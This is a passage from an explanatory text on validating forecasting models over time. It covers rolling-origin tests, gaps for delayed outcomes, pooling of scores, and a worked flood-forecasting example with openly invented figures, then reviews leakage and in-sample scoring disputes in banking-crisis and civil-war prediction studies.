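An expanding window keeps every past event, which matters when events are rare. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, says that most practitioners use it, especially with short series. A sliding window suits problems in which old observations no longer describe the present. Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting*, found an example in weekly COVID-19 counts from Ontario. They forecast two weeks ahead at the end of their study period, using training data from all three phases of the pandemic, the last two, or only the last. Both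 models they compared had the lowest errors when trained on the last phase alone. They made this comparison at one date in one series, so it shows that old data can increase forecast errors but not how often this happens.

A modeller can choose the window length by its score on past origins. The final refit must then use that length. If a nine-year sliding window scored best, refitting on the full record would produce a model from an untested procedure.

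### Keeping the ratio of training to validation data constant

An expanding window gives the model more training data for each successive test. If the modeller divides a record into ten equal parts and tests on one part at a time, the ratio of training to test data is 5 to 1 for the sixth part and 9 to 1 for the tenth. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, argue that an average over such tests is hard to interpret because it mixes estimates made under different conditions.

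Their variant keeps the ratio of training to validation data at 80 to 20. They took the first six of the record's ten parts, trained on the earliest 80% of that stretch and validated on the last 20%. They repeated this with the first seven parts, and so on up to all ten. They left out the five shorter stretches because those had too little training history.

They tested it on about 3.9 million per-second measurements of an icebreaker's fuel use. After tuning each model with three validation schemes, they refit it on the full training data and scored it once on the same later period. These are the results for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, with speed over ground as its speed measurement. R² is the share of variation the model explains, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

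| Scheme used for tuning | R² on the later period |
|---|---|
| Expanding window with constant ratio | 0.688 |
| Separate blocks, each with its own training and validation data | 0.330 |
| Consecutive folds, trained on data from both sides | −0.004 |

The training data, predictors and test period were the same in all three rows, so the differences come from the settings each scheme selected. But the researchers did not include an ordinary expanding window, so the results don't show that the constant ratio is what helped. The share of forecasts within 15% of the true value ranged only from 65.5% to 67.5%. For ridge regression, a linear method that did better than XGBoost, all three schemes selected the same settings.

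Keeping the ratio constant also makes the validation stretch grow with the record, from 1.2 parts to 2, so later folds forecast further beyond their training data. Neighbouring stretches overlap, so some observations count twice. An event forecaster has a fixed horizon and usually needs every test to match it. A sliding window keeps both the ratio and the horizon constant but discards old events.

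### A worked example with quarterly data

Suppose the river authority also plans a year ahead. At the end of each quarter, it forecasts whether each of 40 catchments will have a serious flood in the next four quarters. Its records run from the first quarter of 2006 (2006Q1) to 2025Q4. Each row of data describes one catchment at the end of one quarter, and its outcome is "yes" if a serious flood follows within four quarters.

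The first origin is 2015Q4. The outcome for the 2014Q4 row covers the four quarters of 2015, so the authority knows it by the end of 2015. The outcome for the 2015Q1 row runs to the end of 2016Q1, which is still in the future. The last usable training row is therefore 2014Q4, and the training data contain 36 quarters. The rows for 2015Q1 to 2015Q3 form the gap.

The authority should leave out all the rows in the gap, including those with a known flood. If a catchment flooded in 2015Q3, the outcome for its 2015Q2 row is already "yes", but the outcome for a quiet catchment isn't known until mid-2016. Adding only the outcomes known early would fill the most recent training rows with floods and teach the model that floods had become much more common.

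The `gap` option of scikit-learn's *TimeSeriesSplit* sets how many rows, not dates, to remove from the end of each training set. The authority has 40 catchments per quarter, so with rows sorted by date it needs a gap of 120 (3 × 40) to skip three quarters and a test size of 40 to test on one. A gap of 3 would remove only three catchments from a single quarter and leave almost all the leakage in place.

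A fixed gap also assumes that every outcome arrives after the same delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) deals with insurance claims, which keep developing after they begin. Splitting the data by the date each claim began would have ignored this development, so the researchers based the split on settlement instead. When delays vary, the safest rule is to record when each outcome became known and compare that date with the origin.

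The last origin the authority can score is 2024Q4, whose outcome covers 2025. There are 37 origins from 2015Q4 to 2024Q4, so each catchment has 37 forecasts, for a total of 1,480. The window formula also gives 37 origins, because each test takes up 44 consecutive quarters (36 for training, 3 for the gap, 1 for the origin and 4 for the outcome) and 80 − 44 + 1 = 37.

| Origins | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
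| 2015Q4 to 2021Q4 | 25 | Development |
| 2022Q1 to 2022Q4 | 4 | Dropped |
| 2023Q1 to 2024Q4 | 8 | Held-out period |
| 2025Q1 to 2025Q3 | 3 | Outcomes still unknown |
| 2025Q4 | 1 | Live forecast |

The authority uses the 25 development origins to compare methods, predictors, window lengths and rules for setting the threshold. It may look at these scores as often as it likes, but the score of the option it chooses will tend to be too high, because it chose that option for its high score.

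The authority drops the four origins of 2022 because their outcomes run into 2023, when the held-out period begins. The outcome for 2022Q1 includes only the first quarter of 2023, but the outcome for 2022Q4 covers the whole year and shares three quarters with the outcome for 2023Q1. Without these four origins, the authority knows every development outcome by the end of 2022 and could have made all its choices before the first held-out forecast. The authority makes no test forecasts from 2022, but the rows for that year still enter the training data once their outcomes are known.

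During the held-out period, the authority keeps the procedure fixed but can still refit the coefficients at each origin, as it would in real use. At the 2023 origins, the training rows end between 2022Q1 and 2022Q4. At the 2024 origins, they end between 2023Q1 and 2023Q4, so they include early held-out rows, but only after the authority has stored its forecasts for them. The electricity researchers similarly chose their settings on 90 daily origins, then kept them fixed through a 57-day test as the origin continued to move. The authority can instead freeze the model at the start of the period to keep the held-out rows out of all fitting, but it then tests an older model than the one it would use.

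The authority scores the held-out period once. If it dislikes the result and changes the model, those eight origins become development data, and it has to wait for new outcomes to get another clean test.

Finally, the authority refits the model on every row with a known outcome, from 2006Q1 to 2024Q4. That is 76 quarters, compared with 72 at the last held-out origin. It runs the same tuning and threshold rules as before and issues the live forecast from 2025Q4, which covers 2026. With the forecast, it publishes this statement:

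*This model has no test score of its own. At eight earlier origins, from 2023Q1 to 2024Q4, the same procedure had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.76, a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.53, when 9% of outcomes were floods.*

### Combining precision and recall across origins

These are the authority's invented results for the held-out period, with 40 forecasts at each origin:

| Origin | Floods | Hits | False alarms | Misses | ROC-AUC |
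|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023Q1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.74 |
| 2023Q2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 2023Q3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 2023Q4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 2024Q1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | undefined |
| 2024Q2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 2024Q3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 2024Q4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Total | 30 | 16 | 16 | 14 | |

Precision and recall should be calculated from the totals, which give a precision of 16/32, or 0.50, and a recall of 16/30, or 0.53. Averaging the figures for each origin is a problem because precision is undefined in 2024Q2, which had no alarms, and recall is undefined in 2024Q1, which had no floods. If the authority skips the undefined values, the average precision is 0.47 and the average recall is 0.48. If it counts them as zero, as some software does, the averages fall to 0.41 and 0.42.

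Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, compared averaging scores over folds with computing one score from summed counts in ordinary cross-validation. In one example, a text classifier had 14 hits and 19 false alarms over four folds, a precision of 42%. The average of the four precisions was 60%, because the two folds with few alarms counted as much as the fold with 13 false alarms. They also simulated a million cross-validations of a classifier whose true F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 80%. Computing the F-measure from summed counts gave an almost unbiased estimate. With rare events, averaging over folds gave too high a result when folds with undefined values were skipped, and too low a result when those values were counted as zero.

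Totals give more weight to origins with many floods. This suits readers who want to know what share of alarms will be correct, but the table by origin is also worth publishing. Here, unlike the totals, it shows that recall for the floods of early 2024 rose from 2 in 6 a year ahead to 5 in 6 one quarter ahead.

### Combining ROC-AUC across origins

ROC-AUC is undefined at an origin with no events. The usual choices are to average it over the remaining origins or to pool the forecasts from all origins and compute it once.

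Pooling can mislead because each refit has its own scale. Suppose there are two origins with one event and one non-event each:

| | Event's score | Non-event's score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First origin | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second origin | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pooled | | | 0.75 |

The model ranks the cases perfectly at each origin. The pooled data have four event/non-event pairs, and the model gets one of them wrong, because the event at the first origin (0.3) scores lower than the non-event at the second (0.5). Forman and Scholz found a large drop of this kind in real data. Their classifier's ROC-AUC averaged 0.92 over four folds (0.96, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.87), but was only 0.80 when they pooled the scores. They recommend averaging, unless the study is also meant to penalise scores that are not comparable between folds.

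Pooling can also raise the score when base rates differ between groups, as it did for the two islands with different climates. Hamill and Juras suggest computing the area separately for each group and averaging the areas, weighted by the number of forecasts. The authority has 40 forecasts at every origin, so its seven defined values count equally and their average is 0.76. Weighting by the number of pairs instead would give 0.78, the share of all same-date pairs in the right order. Either average is acceptable if the authority says which one it used.

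Averaging ROC-AUC over origins measures only how well the model ranks catchments on the same date. Suppose another model gives all the catchments the same score each quarter, but raises that score before every wet year. Its ROC-AUC is 0.5 at every origin, although it would be very useful for deciding when to hire extra staff. A forecaster interested in timing needs the pooled figure and probabilities that are comparable across origins. A forecaster with a single river has to use the pooled figure, because one forecast per origin leaves no pairs to compare within an origin.

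When the data drift, the latest origins may be the best guide to the next one. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* allows the modeller to weight folds unequally, provided the weights are fixed before anyone sees the data. Choosing the weights after seeing the scores would be another way of picking the best result.

### The reference forecast at each origin

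The reference forecast has to follow the same rules as the model, so at each origin the authority computes the base rate using only the outcomes it knew by then.

A reference forecast that uses later information makes the model's skill look too low. Suppose the known base rate was about 0.06 throughout the held-out period. A constant forecast of 0.06 has a Brier score of 0.086 on the held-out outcomes, so a model that scores 0.070 has a skill of 0.19. A reference that used the actual share of floods at each origin (15% in 2023, for example) would have a Brier score of 0.082, and the model's skill would fall to 0.14.

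Such a reference also gets a perfect score of zero in 2024Q1, when there were no floods, so the skill formula would divide by zero at that origin. One of the methods Hamill and Juras propose avoids this by averaging the reference's Brier scores over the groups first and then computing skill once.

A reference can also be too easy to beat. Some catchments flood far more often than others, and a forecaster could rank them by their past flood rates without any model. Suppose that ranking has a mean ROC-AUC of 0.68 over the seven origins. The model's skill relative to the ranking is then (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.25. Relative to a reference of 0.5, the model's skill would be 0.52, but the ranking's would be 0.36. More than two thirds of the 0.52 would therefore reflect knowledge the authority already had.

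### Uncertainty when events cluster

In this example, the held-out period has 30 rows with floods but far fewer independent events. Each flood makes the outcome "yes" at up to four successive origins, so the 30 rows come from only eight floods. Two storms caused all eight, one hitting six catchments in 2024Q1 and the other hitting two in 2025Q2.

If the 30 rows were independent, the standard error of the recall would be √(0.53 × 0.47/30), or 0.09. For eight independent floods, it would be 0.18. Even 0.18 is probably too small, because forecasts for catchments in the same storm tend to be right or wrong together.

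Forecast origins are not independent tests when their windows overlap. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) moves a 400-day window forward one day at a time, so neighbouring windows share 399 days. It reports the proportion of windows with a positive result to describe how persistent that result was, and does not treat the windows as independent replications.

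One remedy is to count episodes. The authority can treat a flood as caught if at least one alarm came in the four quarters before it, and treat an unbroken run of alarms in one catchment as a single alarm. Suppose the model caught five of the six floods in the first storm and one of the two in the second, and its 16 false alarms formed five runs. Recall by episode is then 6/8, or 0.75, and precision is 6/11, or 0.55. Recall is higher than in the row count because an alarm in any of the four quarters is enough to count the flood as caught. Figures by episode and by row are therefore not comparable, and the authority should report how early the alarms came alongside recall by episode.

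Another remedy is the block bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling whole stretches of time:

1. Divide the origins into blocks of consecutive dates, each at least as long as the outcome window.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until there are as many origins as before. Keep all the catchments at each origin together.
3. Recompute the score from the stored forecasts.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

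Keeping the blocks whole preserves the overlap between successive outcomes, and keeping the catchments together preserves the effect of a shared storm. Neighbouring blocks are still somewhat dependent.

The authority's held-out period has only two blocks of four origins, one for each year. A draw can contain 2023 twice, 2024 twice or one of each, so the recall can only be 0.58, 0.33 or 0.53. Three possible values are too few to give a reliable interval. The authority should report that its scores are based on two storms. It could also show how much the scores varied between years in the development period, although the 25 origins in that period make only about six blocks.

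Long, dense records allow more test blocks. Chittamuru and colleagues divided the later period of their ship's data into 100 consecutive blocks and compared two models by their average squared errors in each. They reasoned that treating every one-second record as independent would greatly overstate the sample size. Ridge regression beat XGBoost in 62 to 71 of the 100 blocks, depending on the set-up, and all nine differences were statistically significant. Such comparisons should always use the differences between the two models on the same blocks, since periods that are hard to predict tend to be hard for both.

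### How often to refit

The validation should refit the model as often as the forecaster will in practice. Otherwise, the score measures a different procedure. Software defaults can cause this mismatch. By default, the tool described in Sequential Parameter Optimization's *model selection.split ts cv* trains the model on the first fold and never refits it, but users can ask for a refit at every fold or every few folds.

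Refitting and tuning at every origin can take a lot of computation. If the authority compares 20 settings at eight earlier dates and then fits the winner, each origin takes 161 fits and the 25 development origins take 4,025. Tuning only at the fourth-quarter origins, while still refitting every quarter, would reduce the total to 1,145. Either schedule takes minutes for a logistic regression, but a large neural network may be practical to test only with the shorter one.

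Refitting less often frequently reduces accuracy only a little. Zanotti tested ten methods on two collections of retail sales, one of 28,298 daily series and one of 15,053 weekly series. Each method fitted a single model to all the series in a collection, much as the authority fits one model to all its catchments. Refitting every month instead of every week often cut computing time by about 75%, and never refitting cut it by about 90%. Even without any refit during the test year, errors in the sales forecasts rose by less than 5% for most methods, and some forecasts on the weekly data improved. Forecasts of the range of likely sales worsened slightly more.

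Zanotti notes that demand was stable in both collections. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), found that infrequent refitting harms models fitted to many series at once less than models fitted to one series each, so a forecaster with a single river has more reason to be careful about refitting infrequently.

The refit schedule matters much more when the problem changes. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated classifiers with a limited number of refits and a delay before each new model took effect. Some refit at regular intervals, and others refit when recent errors rose or a statistical test detected a change. For models that stayed fixed between refits, regular refitting gave higher accuracy than triggered refitting after both sudden and gradual changes, by about 9 to 16 percentage points on artificial data. The error trigger used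 most of its refits responding to random noise before the change happened, and the statistical test tended to miss gradual change. Triggers did better only when the data switched back and forth between two states.

In Dasari's simulations, the true outcome arrived immediately after each forecast. The authority waits a year for its outcomes, so a refit triggered by forecast errors would come even later. This delay strengthens the case for refitting on a regular schedule, with extra refits after known changes such as a new dam.

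*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) offers a simple rule for those extra refits: refit when

probability of a change > cost of refitting / cost of keeping an outdated model

If a refit costs £5,000 in staff time and checks, and using an outdated model for a year would cost £50,000 in avoidable damage, the authority should refit once it thinks a change is more than 10% likely. The validation must also apply whatever refitting rule the authority adopts, estimating the probability of a change at each origin from what the authority knew on that date.

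## How large has the gap been in real forecasting problems?

In a study of banking crises, a random forest had a ROC-AUC of 0.999 on the data used to fit it but 0.521 in a rolling-origin test. Logistic regression scored higher in the rolling-origin test (0.852) than on the data used to fit it (0.810). The gap can therefore cover almost the whole range between chance (0.5) and a perfect score (1) for one method and be negative for another. In research on civil wars, critics traced a published advantage for random forests first to an in-sample score and later to leakage. Researchers have argued over both cases.

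### Banking crises in 15 countries

Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, tested whether machine-learning methods forecast such crises better than logistic regression (logit). Their data covered 22 crises in 15 advanced economies from 1970 to 2016. Each row describes one country in one quarter, with ten predictors, including credit relative to GDP, house prices, share prices and the current account balance.

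The outcome for a quarter is "yes" if a crisis begins 5 to 12 quarters later, which leaves the authorities at least a year to act. The researchers dropped quarters during a crisis and the four quarters just before one. That left 1,780 rows, of which 171 were "yes", or about eight for each crisis.

They compared logit with four other methods: a single decision tree, nearest neighbours, a random forest and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They chose the settings for these four by cross-validation on data from before 2005Q3, leaving out blocks of 12 consecutive quarters for all countries at once. They set each threshold on the training data, giving equal weight to the miss rate and the false-positive rate, which is equivalent to maximising recall minus the false-positive rate. That measure is 0 for a forecaster who always or never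 raises an alarm.

The researchers fitted and scored each model on the full record to get the in-sample scores. For the rolling-origin scores, which they call recursive, they refitted each model every quarter from 2005Q3. An outcome can take 12 quarters to become known, so a forecast made in 2006Q1 could train only on rows up to 2003Q1. The researchers note that some later outcomes are already known if a crisis has begun in the meantime. Training on those rows would make crises look more common than they were, as in the flood example.

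These are the scores for the models with all ten predictors, with precision and recall calculated from the published counts:

| Method | ROC-AUC, in-sample | ROC-AUC, recursive | Precision, in-sample | Precision, recursive | Recall, in-sample | Recall, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.810 | 0.852 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree | 0.901 | 0.544 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
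| Nearest neighbours | 0.997 | 0.366 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Random forest | 0.999 | 0.521 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Support vector machine | 0.989 | 0.629 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Logit has the lowest in-sample score on every measure and the highest recursive score on every measure. Someone choosing a method by its in-sample scores would have picked the random forest, whose recursive forecasts were useless. The counts show this more plainly:

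| | Forest, in-sample | Forest, recursive | Logit, in-sample | Logit, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 171 | 10 | 119 | 45 |
| False alarms | 16 | 41 | 297 | 35 |
| Misses | 0 | 50 | 52 | 15 |
| Correct negatives | 1,593 | 200 | 1,312 | 206 |

In the recursive test, the forest raised an alarm in 17% of pre-crisis quarters and 17% of tranquil ones, so its alarms gave no information about which quarters preceded a crisis.

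The support vector machine's recursive ROC-AUC of 0.629 looks doubtful. That model raised an alarm in 15% of pre-crisis quarters and 34% of tranquil ones, which suggests a figure below 0.5. The results for a forest with only macroeconomic predictors conflict more clearly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.771 but 66 false alarms and no hits. With a fixed threshold, the 66 highest scores would all belong to tranquil quarters, and the ROC-AUC could not exceed 175/241, or 0.73. Some ROC software automatically reverses the ranking when events tend to have lower scores than non-events, which would turn 0.371 into 0.629. Thresholds that changed from quarter to quarter could also explain part of the conflict. Under either explanation, the alarm counts for the forest with all ten predictors would still show no skill.

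### The effect of a higher base rate

The in-sample and recursive scores come from different sets of rows. Pre-crisis quarters made up 171 of 1,780 rows (9.6%) in the full record and 60 of 301 (19.9%) in the recursive test. Precision rises with the base rate, so the two precision columns are not directly comparable.

Putting the recursive recall and false-positive rate into the precision formula with a base rate of 9.6% gives these figures:

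| | Precision, in-sample | Precision, recursive | Recursive precision restated at a 9.6% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Random forest | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

About three quarters of logit's apparent gain in precision comes from the higher base rate. The restatement makes the forest's fall in precision even larger. The forest's precision is almost equal to the base rate in both cases, as it would be if alarms were raised at random.

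### How much of the gap is optimism?

The forest's ROC-AUC fell by 0.478, but this figure includes effects besides optimism. The in-sample forest trained on all 22 crises, whereas the first recursive forest trained on nearly 60% of the pre-crisis rows. The recursive score covers only the last part of the record, when crises may have had different causes. It also pools forecasts from successive refits, which may not be on the same scale.

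Some of the fall must still come from optimism, because crises are partly unpredictable. Beutel and colleagues cite an economic model by Boissay, Collard and Smets (2016) that generates artificial crises with known probabilities. Even a forecaster who used those probabilities would miss about a third of them. A forest that misses none of 171 pre-crisis quarters and raises only 16 false alarms has almost certainly fitted chance features of its data.

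The data make this easy because a country's economy changes slowly, so the eight or so quarters before a crisis resemble one another. A forest can learn to recognise each of these runs separately, without learning what they have in common. Beutel and colleagues also suggest that a forest works best when its trees make different errors, which may be hard to achieve when rows are so closely related. Their tuned forest considered nine of the ten predictors at every split, which left little room for the trees to differ. It required at least 16 observations in each final group, so the near-perfect in-sample score did not depend on fully grown trees.

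Logit's recursive ROC-AUC was 0.042 higher than its in-sample score of 0.810, so the later period was not simply harder to forecast. Corbett's approximation suggests that the in-sample score was about 0.02 too high, with 11 coefficients, 1,780 rows and the same density of scores as in the medical examples. The true excess was probably larger, since the rows are not independent. The later period must have suited logit well enough to outweigh both this optimism and the smaller training sets used in the recursive forecasts.

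Other tests of the same logit model confirm how much the period matters. Its ROC-AUC was 0.681 when the researchers fitted it only to rows from 2005Q3 onwards and scored it on the earlier ones, and 0.881 when they fitted it once to rows up to 2005Q2 and scored it on later data. A forecaster could not have obtained the second figure at the time, because the outcome of the 2005Q2 row depends on events up to 2008Q2.

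Researchers could separate optimism from the effects of time by scoring the forest on blocks of quarters held out from across the whole record. The difference between that score and 0.999 would roughly estimate optimism, and the rest of the fall would reflect change over time and shorter training records. Beutel and colleagues used block cross-validation to choose settings but published no scores from it, so the 0.478 cannot be divided this way.

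### How firm is the result?

The 60 pre-crisis rows in the recursive test come from only nine crises. Eight began between 2007Q3 and 2009Q1, as part of the global financial crisis, and the ninth began in Italy in 2011. Of the 60 rows, 49 predate the first of these crises. Doing well on this test therefore meant detecting the approach of one worldwide crisis using data on earlier, mostly national ones.

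The published 90% intervals for the ROC-AUC run from 0.797 to 0.906 for logit and from 0.454 to 0.588 for the forest. They treat rows as independent, so they understate the uncertainty. The difference between the two models is too large to be explained by a few lucky rows, but nine crises can't show how either model would do in a crisis with other causes.

Beutel and colleagues also varied their set-up. These are the recursive results with all ten predictors:

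| Change to the set-up | ROC-AUC, logit | ROC-AUC, forest | Recall minus false-positive rate, logit | Recall minus false-positive rate, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.521 | 0.605 | −0.003 |
| Growth rates instead of deviations from trend | 0.712 | 0.503 | 0.485 | −0.046 |
| Data from 1980 onwards only | 0.809 | 0.555 | 0.505 | −0.041 |
| Another list of crisis dates | 0.770 | 0.629 | 0.527 | 0.062 |

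Logit was well ahead each time, although its score changed by as much as 0.14. It did not always lead when the models used fewer predictors. With the other list of crisis dates and only credit and asset-price predictors, logit's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.089, compared with 0.305 for nearest neighbours, 0.207 for the support vector machine and 0.190 for the forest.

Using fewer predictors also narrowed the forest's gap. With the original crisis dates and only the three credit and asset-price predictors, the forest's ROC-AUC fell from 0.994 in-sample to 0.730 in the recursive test, while logit's hardly changed (0.736 and 0.737). Adding seven more predictors raised logit's recursive score to 0.852 and lowered the forest's to 0.521.

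The researchers made logit's alarms more reliable by counting only the forecasts whose probability was significantly above or below the threshold. This gave 33 hits and 5 false alarms, a precision of 0.87, but discarded more than half of the forecasts. The 33 hits are 55% of the 60 pre-crisis quarters, compared with 75% when every forecast counts.

### The dispute over machine learning and banking crises

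Earlier studies had favoured machine learning. Alessi and Detken (2018) compared a random forest with two versions of logit using k-fold cross-validation. Beutel and colleagues report that the forest had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 and the logit models had 0.84 and 0.93. They question whether the forest's lead of 0.01 over the better logit model was statistically significant.

Beutel and colleagues object mainly to the validation method. If neighbouring quarters fall in different folds, models train on near-copies of the test rows, which helps a forest more than logit. They say that cross-validation estimates often seem closer to in-sample performance than to performance on later data. Their own results fit that view, but they did not rerun Alessi and Detken's models recursively.

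*Toward robust early-warning models* (Holopainen and Sarlin, 2015) compared methods on European data both by cross-validation and recursively, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Every machine-learning method except decision trees beat logit in the recursive test too, as Beutel and colleagues acknowledge. Holopainen and Sarlin also found that averages of all their methods' forecasts performed well and varied less than single models.

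Beutel and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the training data. In Holopainen and Sarlin's study, more than 95% of the pre-crisis quarters fell in the test period, leaving only a handful to train the first models. The result may depend on which few crises came early.

This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would remove most of the early crises from the larger data set and see whether machine learning then outperformed logit. The version with data from 1980 onwards is a mild form of this test, dropping about a sixth of the rows, and logit still performed better. The two studies also began their recursive tests in the same quarter, 2005Q3, and both depend heavily on the global financial crisis, so even if they agreed, they would not be independent evidence about the next crisis.

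The journal version of the study, *Does Machine Learning Help us Predict Banking Crises* (2019), reaches the same conclusion as the 2018 paper. The researchers have released their code, but according to *Codes for Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (JFS, 2019)*, they cannot share some of the data because it is proprietary. Other researchers can therefore check the method and apply it to similar data, but they cannot repeat the study exactly from public files.

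### A civil-war model scored on its own training data

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues compared a random forest with three versions of logistic regression in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (2016). Their main data set had 90 variables and 7,140 rows, each for one country in one year between 1945 and 2000. A civil war began in about 1.6% of the rows. They reported a ROC-AUC of 0.91 for the forest, describing the score as cross-validated. They also reported that the forest correctly predicted nine of twenty new civil wars in data from after 2000, while logistic regression predicted none.

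The article was influential. In 2017, its journal received two independent critiques of it, which led to the journal's first replication forum. The journal's editor recounts this in *Adventures in Replication* (Gill, 2019).

One of the critiques, *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it* (Neunhoeffer and Sternberg 2019), uses the article and its program code to show that the 0.91 was an in-sample score. The original researchers had used cross-validation only to choose how many predictors the forest considers at each split. The software then refit the forest on all the data with the best setting, and the researchers scored it on the same data.

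An in-sample ROC-AUC of 0.91 is low for a random forest, but each tree in this one was grown on a random draw of 90 war onsets and only 30 peaceful years, to deal with the rarity of civil wars. Nearly all the peaceful years were therefore new to any given tree.

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg reproduced the error on simulated data with 2,000 observations, 5% events and 90 predictors unrelated to the outcome. Correct cross-validation and separate test data both gave scores close to the no-skill values of 0.5 for ROC-AUC and 0.05 for PR-AUC. Scoring the tuned forest on its own training data gave much higher scores. So did discarding non-events to balance the classes before dividing the data into folds. Half of each test fold then consists of events, so even a useless model has a PR-AUC of about 0.5.

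They then applied the original procedure to the civil-war data, fitting the forest to 1945–1989 (88 onsets) and testing it on 1990–2000 (28 onsets). PR-AUC fell from 0.43 in-sample to 0.07 on the later years. The base rate fell only from about 1.7% to 1.5%, which explains hardly any of the drop. The later PR-AUC is still above the no-skill value of 0.015.

The claim about data from after 2000 had a different problem. The posted code took the forest's predictions for the 7,140 original rows, drew 737 of them at random, and matched them with the outcomes of 737 new rows. The predictions were therefore for different countries and years than the outcomes. The posted file of new data also had too few variables to run the forest.

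### The original authors' reply

In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2018), the original authors acknowledged two significant errors. Two of their figures were wrong, including a ROC curve that implied a ROC-AUC of 0.97 instead of 0.91. A team member had also posted the wrong code and data for the test after 2000, and later lost parts of the originals. The authors said they had run a proper test. They rebuilt the data and code from scratch, got results very similar to the published ones, and wrote, "we stand by our findings".

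They also objected to splitting the data at 1989, because the end of the Cold War had sharply changed the pattern of civil wars. This is a fair reason to expect low scores in that test. But a forecaster working in 1989 would have faced the same break, and a single split at a quieter date would be a poor test of how the model handles change.

In their reply, Muchlinski and colleagues treated the 0.91 as confirmed because one of the critics had reproduced it. Reproducing it showed that the calculation was right, but the score was still in-sample. For evidence on new data, they relied on their rebuilt test and on a study by Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), which had also found that forests performed better. Researchers later found leakage in both.

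### Leakage through missing values

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that were published with complete code and data. They found errors in four, the only ones that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression.

In the revised test by Muchlinski and colleagues, more than 95% of the values in the post-2000 data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values. The researchers had filled these gaps using the training and test data together, with the outcome as one of the inputs. Whether a war had begun therefore influenced the values later used to predict it.

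The filled-in values favoured the forest over logistic regression. For agricultural exports, for example, they lay in one narrow range for peaceful years and another for war years, although the recorded values for the two groups overlapped widely. A forest can pick out a narrow range in the middle of a scale, while a logistic regression with one coefficient per variable can only raise or lower the probability steadily along it.

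Two other papers had reused the filled-in version of the 1945–2000 data: Colaresi and Mahmood's study and a 2019 comment by Yu Wang, the other critic in the replication forum. Kapoor and Narayanan repeated all three analyses after filling in the missing values without letting information pass between the training and test data. These are the ROC-AUCs for the leading machine-learning model in each paper and the logistic regression that did best after correction:

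| Paper and test | Model | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, years after 2000 | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, years after 1988 | Random forest | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang, shuffled cross-validation | AdaBoost | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.81 |

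The machine-learning models' scores fell by between 0.12 and 0.30. In the two papers where most of the data were present, logistic regression's score hardly changed. When Kapoor and Narayanan replaced Wang's shuffled cross-validation with a forward split, AdaBoost's score fell further, to 0.77, while the same logistic regression scored 0.80.

The fall from 0.94 to 0.64 measures leakage, not optimism in the strict sense, because both scores come from data that the researchers intended as a separate test set. The corrected figure is also a poor guide to what a forest could achieve with proper data, because 95% of the test set's values are missing, which leaves little to forecast from. Kapoor and Narayanan do not endorse using this test set. It has only 19 war onsets, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 by the Hanley–McNeil formula, so the difference between the corrected scores of 0.64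 and 0.68 could easily be due to chance.

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg's reanalysis used the same filled-in file for 1945–2000, so their out-of-sample PR-AUC of 0.07 may also be too high. Kapoor and Narayanan found another fault in that file, which lists the outcome as peace in 777 rows where the original data do not record whether a war began.

The original authors' published reply came out before this analysis and does not address the leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan write that Muchlinski responded to drafts of their paper, but they do not report what he said.

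In the fourth paper with errors, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) reported that AdaBoost was right in 99.0% of cases, against 86.1% for always predicting peace. But some of the model's predictors were other records of the same wars. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this and other errors, AdaBoost's accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points, to 97.4%. That was no better than simply predicting that each country would stay at war or at peace as in the year before, which was right in 97.5% of cases.

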